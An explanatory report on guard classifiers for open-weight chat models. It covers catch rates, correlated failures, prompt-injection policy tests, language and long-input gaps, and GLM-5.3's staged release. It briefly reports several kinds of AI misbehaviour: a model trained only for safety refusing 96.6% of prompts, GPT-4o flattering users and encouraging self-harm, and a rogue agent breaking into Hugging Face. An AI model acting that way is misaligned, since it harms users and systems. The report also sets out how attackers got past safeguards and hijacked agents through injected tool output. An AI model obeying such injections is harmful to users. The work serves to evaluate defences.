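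The guard prevents 888 harmful answers and blocks 19,800 harmless requests, about 22 for each harmful answer prevented. The chat model would have refused some of those requests anyway, so the guard causes somewhat fewer than 19,800 additional refusals.

If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the guard would prevent about 89 harmful answers and block 19,980 harmless requests, or about 225 for each harmful answer prevented. The same guard could therefore be a good choice for a service that attracts a lot of abuse and a poor one for an internal office assistant. The choice also depends on how severe the harm is. Most operators would accept 225 unnecessary refusals to prevent one answer that gives serious help with a weapon, but probably not to prevent one rude joke.

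### Why the catch rate must come from the model's own failures

The 80% in this example is the guard's recall on the 1,110 requests that the chat model wrongly answered. Its recall on a general collection of harmful prompts is a different number, because the chat model would refuse most of those prompts anyway. If the guard and the chat model tend to fail on the same requests, recall on the whole collection overstates how many of the chat model's failures the guard would catch.

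Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests are plainly worded and 2,000 are disguised. The chat model answers 2% of the plain ones and 47.5% of the disguised ones. The guard catches 90% of the plain ones and 40% of the disguised ones. Within each group, the two systems' errors are unrelated.

| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests the guard would catch | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
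| Requests the chat model answers | 160 | 950 | 1,110 |
| Those answered requests that the guard catches | 144 | 380 | 524 |
| Harmful answers left | 16 | 570 | 586 |

The guard's recall on all harmful requests is 80%, but it catches only 47% of the chat model's failures. It leaves 586 harmful answers instead of 222. If $m$ and $g$ are the chances that the model and the guard fail on a given request, the chance that both fail is

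$$E[mg] = E[m]\,E[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(m, g)$$

The covariance is positive when the same requests are hard for both the model and the guard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes Eckhardt and Lee's proof that variation in the difficulty of cases is enough to make independently written versions of software fail together. It also cites evidence that language models from different vendors agree on a majority of the cases that both get wrong.

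Shared training can add to the overlap. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on data collected for Llama 3's safety fine-tuning, and used Llama 3 to label answers. A type of harm missing from that data could easily get past both models. The guard still removed 86% of Llama 3's English violations in Meta's tests, so the overlap was far from complete. Meta's figures suit the calculation because they are based on the chat model's own harmful answers.

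In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard for agents turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes (19.9%), with false positives in 0.5% of cases. This is lower than the 80% catch rate in the example, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because turning a failure into a success may be harder than blocking it. Still, the result suggests that operators shouldn't assume 80% without testing.

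An operator with suitable prompts can test what a guard adds fairly easily by running the chat model without it, collecting the harmful answers, and counting how many the guard stops. This is slow if the chat model rarely gives harmful answers. At a failure rate of 3%, it takes about 3,300 prompts to collect 100 failures.

### A short instruction as a cheaper layer

A system prompt or developer message can reduce harm without a second model. Reflection AI also ran its indirect prompt injection tests with a short policy added to the software that runs the agent. Under the policy, the agent should treat tool output as data, ignore any instructions in it, and continue with the user's task. The table shows how often agents carried out the hidden instruction in two sets of tasks.

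| Model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the policy prevented 84% of successful attacks on the first set and 70% on the second. With no attack, it reduced task completion only slightly, by 1.1 percentage points on the first set and 3.3 points (about two tasks) on the second. The remaining 11.6% is consistent with OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss follows system messages less reliably than o4-mini does.

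Reflection AI used one fixed attack message, both with and without the policy. An attacker who knew about the policy could write a message to get around it, and the tests did not measure how often this would work. They also did not include a comparison with a guard on the same tasks.

*GuardianAgentBench* compares a guard with safety instructions in the system prompt, though on agents' failures in general. The guard improved the scores of all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and beat the safety instructions every time. The guard's lead over the instructions was largest for the strongest models, reaching 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions helped weaker models more than stronger ones.

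Broad instructions to be cautious can make a model refuse legitimate requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised its false refusals from 8% to 39%, a larger increase than the guard caused. Reflection AI's policy probably caused fewer false refusals because it forbids one specific thing that honest users rarely need. But because it is so specific, it would not stop a user who asks directly for a scam email.

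### Unfamiliar harms, other languages and long inputs

Guards are much worse at detecting kinds of failure missing from their training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guards built on six base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They caught 84% to 93% of unsafe content of a familiar kind, but their average recall across seven unfamiliar kinds was only about 21% to 33%. Recall was zero for insecure code, which has little in common with the hate and violence the guards were trained on, but 61% to 86% for controlling behaviour.

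With an added measure of how unusual the text was, the largest Qwen model's recall on adversarial prompts rose from 32.0% to 50.5%, but its recall on insecure code stayed at zero. An operator with an unusual risk needs a guard whose policy and training cover it, or a separate tool. For insecure code, Meta supplies Code Shield, which checks generated programs with conventional code analysis.

Two guards that cover the same subject can still disagree about what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's F1 on OpenAI's moderation set was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, strict mode scored higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen team found more disagreement over requests than over answers, and suggests that some test designers block risky questions before they reach the chat model while others trust the model to answer them safely. The best mode for an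 operator depends on how much they trust their chat model.

Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard entirely on English conversations and did not guarantee its performance in other languages. In the Qwen team's tests, WildGuard's F1 on requests fell from 93.9 in English to 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages and dialects, scored 92.1, 88.9 and 88.4 in the same three languages in strict mode. Support for a language still does not guarantee quality. Zaghouani and colleagues offer their Albanian prompts for building and testing guards in a language with almost no safety tools.

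Llama Guard accepts conversations with several turns, but its training data contained only single requests and answers, with at most 4,096 tokens, while Beam can handle a million. A long conversation can also become harmful gradually, with no single message that looks unsafe by itself. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guards and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant retrieved document to their input could reverse a verdict. Operators who let users upload files should therefore test the guard with files attached.

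Because these guards are language models, hostile input can also make them stop classifying. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that two of the ten guards it tested sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict. Software can keep such text from users by accepting only the expected labels and blocking the request or response if the guard outputs anything else.

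### Delay and cost

A guard that checks both requests and answers has to run twice for every exchange. An 8-billion-parameter guard is a modest addition to Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, but it needs more computation per token than a 4-billion-parameter chat model on a laptop. Smaller guards are often nearly as good. With the better mode chosen for each test set, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 88.1 on English requests, compared with 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Guards can also be compressed. Storing Llama Guard 3's weights less precisely made it more than 40% smaller and lowered its English F1 on answers only from 0.939 to 0.936.

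For some jobs, a much smaller classifier is enough. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters and is designed to detect only attempts to override a model's instructions. In Meta's tests, it caught 97.5% of direct attempts from outside its training data, with false alarms on 3.9% of harmless text. It caught 71.4% of instructions hidden in other material, with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%.

Checking answers also causes delay. Chat products usually display text as the model writes it, but an ordinary guard needs the complete answer. The operator must either make the user wait or risk showing harmful text before the guard can stop it. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by labelling each token as it appears, with a modest loss of accuracy. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses signals from inside the chat model, so no separate safety model has to reread the conversation. In the paper's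 classification tests, the guard produced a score every ten tokens.

Jev saves work by reviewing an answer only when the request gets an intermediate harm score. It blocks requests with high scores and lets through those with low scores without reviewing the answers, so it misses any harmful answer to a request that looks innocent.

A developer can also use a guard during training and leave it out of the finished product. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers Qwen3Guard labelled safe. When safety was the only goal, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything (96.6% of prompts, up from 12.9%). When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the model's answers to a set of adversarial prompts safe, up from 64.7%, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. A large Qwen model rated only 86.5%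 safe, up from 47.5%.

These figures are for direct answers. When the model reasoned before answering, the training produced similar safety gains but lowered its score on difficult science questions from 55.9% to 51.2%. Because this protection is in the chat model's weights rather than in a separate guard, further fine-tuning of the chat model can erode it.

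## Why developers recommend a guard and who ends up running one

The developer of an open-weight model can train a guard classifier, publish it and advise people to use it. Whoever runs the model decides whether to install the classifier.

### What developers supply

Many large developers publish a guard. Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten leading organisations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They mention three companion guards: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Google also publishes ShieldGemma and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, so at least five of the ten organisations have a guard. Meta, which was not in the survey, supplies Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield.

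Advice to operators is less uniform. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that some operators will need their own safeguards. This is close to a recommendation, but each operator has to work out whether it applies to them.

The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), explains how to run the model locally and reports that its cyber capability developed faster than expected. The card mentions no guard or other safety measure. Yet Tse and colleagues, in the framework Z.AI wrote with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, list releasing a safety classifier alongside the weights as an example of best practice.

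### Reasons for a separate guard

Some of the reasons for keeping a guard apart from the chat model are weaker when the weights are public.

The best-supported reason to recommend a guard is that safety fine-tuning leaves rare failures, such as those that repeated attacks found in Beam. A guard can catch some of these failures, as Llama Guard 3 did for Llama 3, but it catches fewer when both models fail on the same requests.

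Different operators, such as a school and a security firm, also need different limits, and the wording of a request often doesn't settle which limit should apply. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.AI designed GLM-5.3's protections to separate malicious activity from bug fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. An operator who knows its customers can often tell these apart better than the developer can, and several guards accept a policy that the operator writes. But a guard can't undo the chat model's own refusals, so custom policies mainly help operators who want to be stricter than the developer.

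Updating a guard is easier than retraining a chat model. Casper and colleagues illustrate why this matters with OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A better guard partly substitutes for a recall, but only for operators who install it. They should test it first, since newer guards aren't always better.

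In principle, a guard also lets a developer train the chat model to refuse less and so avoid the excessive caution of Llama 2. Leaving more of the blocking to a guard is a reasonable trade-off for a hosted service but a worse one for an open-weight model, because users can leave the guard out. Adding a guard doesn't reduce false refusals unless the developer also makes the chat model less cautious.

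Finally, a guard produces records of its verdicts in a fixed form, often with a category, so an operator's staff can review mistakes and notice an account that makes hundreds of suspicious requests. A chat model's refusals are harder to count because they are ordinary prose. But the developer of an open-weight model sees the guard's records only if the operator shares them, and an organisation that chose a local model to keep sensitive data on its own premises has good reason not to.

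### After the download

A developer can't force people who download a model to run it behind a guard. Casper and colleagues therefore leave such filters off their list of technical safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models, although they say that releasing filters alongside the weights is very valuable.

A licence could require a guard, but GLM-5.3's apparently doesn't. noze's online review of the release, *GLM-5.3*, describes the licence as close to MIT, a standard licence with very few conditions, apart from one clause with a 10-billion-dollar threshold. A stricter licence would only constrain people who chose to follow it. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when people upload modified versions of a model.

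Responsibility for harm caused by a modified open model is also unsettled. Tse and colleagues write that, under the European Union's Code of Practice, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An operator who leaves out a guard doesn't modify the model, so this rule would probably not apply to them.

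### Moving the burden to pretraining and to hosts

Tse and colleagues adapted an earlier framework that relied on checking customers' identities, restricting what goes in and out of the model, and overseeing where companies deploy it. These measures all require control of the interface between the user and the model. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues shift the burden to pretraining and to the companies that distribute, adapt and host the models.

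They also want developers to judge an open model by the highest capability a well-resourced group could get from it by fine-tuning. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, whose provider can still restrict access and monitor use.

The case for filtering pretraining data is strongest in biology, where filtered models resisted retraining better than models with safeguards added later. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability, which is closely tied to defensive security work. A further difficulty is that hacking ability also appears to increase after pretraining. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Z.AI reports a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to GLM-5.3's model card, the two have the same base model and every gain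 came from later training.

This ability appeared long after pretraining, so filtering the corpus could not have been a response to it. Another of Tse and colleagues' recommendations fits the case better. They advise developers to repeat the relevant safety tests whenever they materially change the data, the later training, the tools or the form of release.

Hosting companies matter more as models grow. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 GB as the minimum for running it. Most people who use a model of this size will probably reach it through a hosting company, which can run one guard for all its customers. Tse and colleagues likewise see distribution platforms and downstream operators as the main remaining place for identity checks and usage monitoring. However, a customer who dislikes one host's guard can switch hosts, and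 smaller models run on a laptop without any host.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

A developer can also delay giving up control of a model. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspended release. In the yellow zone, a developer might offer the model only through its own service, give access to vetted researchers, or let approved users download it.

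Casper and colleagues examine more technical ways to give partial access. One splits the model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow because the machine and server must communicate for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another publishes an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than large chat models have.

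Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but briefly withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its controls. According to The Standard's report of the announcement, selected launch partners would get access first and a wider group later. Z.AI would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. The weights appeared on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to Cornelißen.

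Tse and colleagues present the same sequence as a practical example of choosing a release channel. They write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Their source is Z.AI's own post of 14 August, which the company published before it released the weights. The post is good evidence that Z.AI planned to do this, but only weak evidence that it finished the evaluations, particularly as Z.AI co-wrote the framework. Their account of the release also omits the trusted-access programme.

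That programme lets Z.AI reserve a function for verified users on its own service, but anyone with the weights has whatever abilities they contain. The model card presents the high cyber scores with no indication that the downloadable version is weaker. The Standard also lists three protections that Z.AI said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights, so people who download them have screening and monitoring only if they install their own.

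Some of the outside evidence on the result comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Its report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, though it acknowledges that the model's abilities also help defenders. Measuring what the two-week delay achieved would require running the same tests on the version from before it.

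The two-week delay gave selected partners a short head start. That is enough time to find some flaws, but defenders also have to write fixes and get users to install them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

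Even so short a delay was unusual. Casper and colleagues surveyed the reports on ten popular 2025 models, and none mentioned staged release. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and gpt-oss was the only model with published tests of what it could do after harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have done more than they reported.

### How many operators run a guard

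The public figures are download counts, which are a poor measure of guard use. By 6 September 2026, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the previous month, although the weights had been available for less than two weeks. That figure doesn't measure how many operators or customers use the model, because one operator may download it many times and a host with a million customers may need to download it only once. Guard downloads wouldn't show how many operators run a guard either, because researchers download guards to test them and some operators write their own filters.

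Neither Casper and colleagues nor Tse and colleagues report what share of operators or hosting platforms run a guard. Both explain why use of open models is hard to track, and Tse and colleagues say that methods for monitoring models after release are underdeveloped. Surveying hosting companies would be a feasible start, since they know what they run and there are far fewer of them than downloaders.

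The missing number matters a great deal. Let $u$ be the share of a model's harmful answers that would arise on copies with a guard, and $c$ the share of those that the guard stops. Across all copies, the guard then prevents a share

$$R = u\,c$$

of harmful answers. With $c = 0.8$, it prevents 72% if $u$ is 0.9 but only 8% if $u$ is 0.1. Someone looking for harmful answers is also more likely to choose a copy without a guard, so $u$ is probably lower than the guarded share of ordinary use. A survey that counted only operators would therefore make guards look more protective than they are.

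### What open weights offer defenders

Users who have a model's weights can run it without a guard, but they can also build a better guard. They can test one against their own chat model's failures, retrain it for a language such as Albanian, or use a design like PGuard that needs access to the chat model's internal activity. Customers of a closed service usually have to accept the provider's filter without being able to inspect it. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's safety claims, and Tse and colleagues point out that these researchers can simulate attacks with the tools real attackers would use.

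The Standard reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Z.AI argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, instead of depending on a few closed providers. A guard that blocked every request involving an exploit would have hindered Hugging Face's defense.

Advocates of open release also argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Tse and colleagues accept this and propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. They add that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

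Z.AI's own scores for GLM-5.3 show that how much the model helps attackers depends on which models they can already use. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, it scored 84.5, which is little improvement on the 83.3 of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, another open-weight model. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, far below the 78.0 of Anthropic's best model in the comparison, but no other open-weight model scored above 40.0. GLM-5.3 is therefore a clear step up for attackers who can't get past the closed companies' safeguards, the people restricted access was meant to stop, though attackers who can get past them have a better model available.

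Each open release also shifts the baseline, because it becomes part of what is already available when the next developer makes the comparison. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by $1.05^{10} - 1$, or about 63%, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release.
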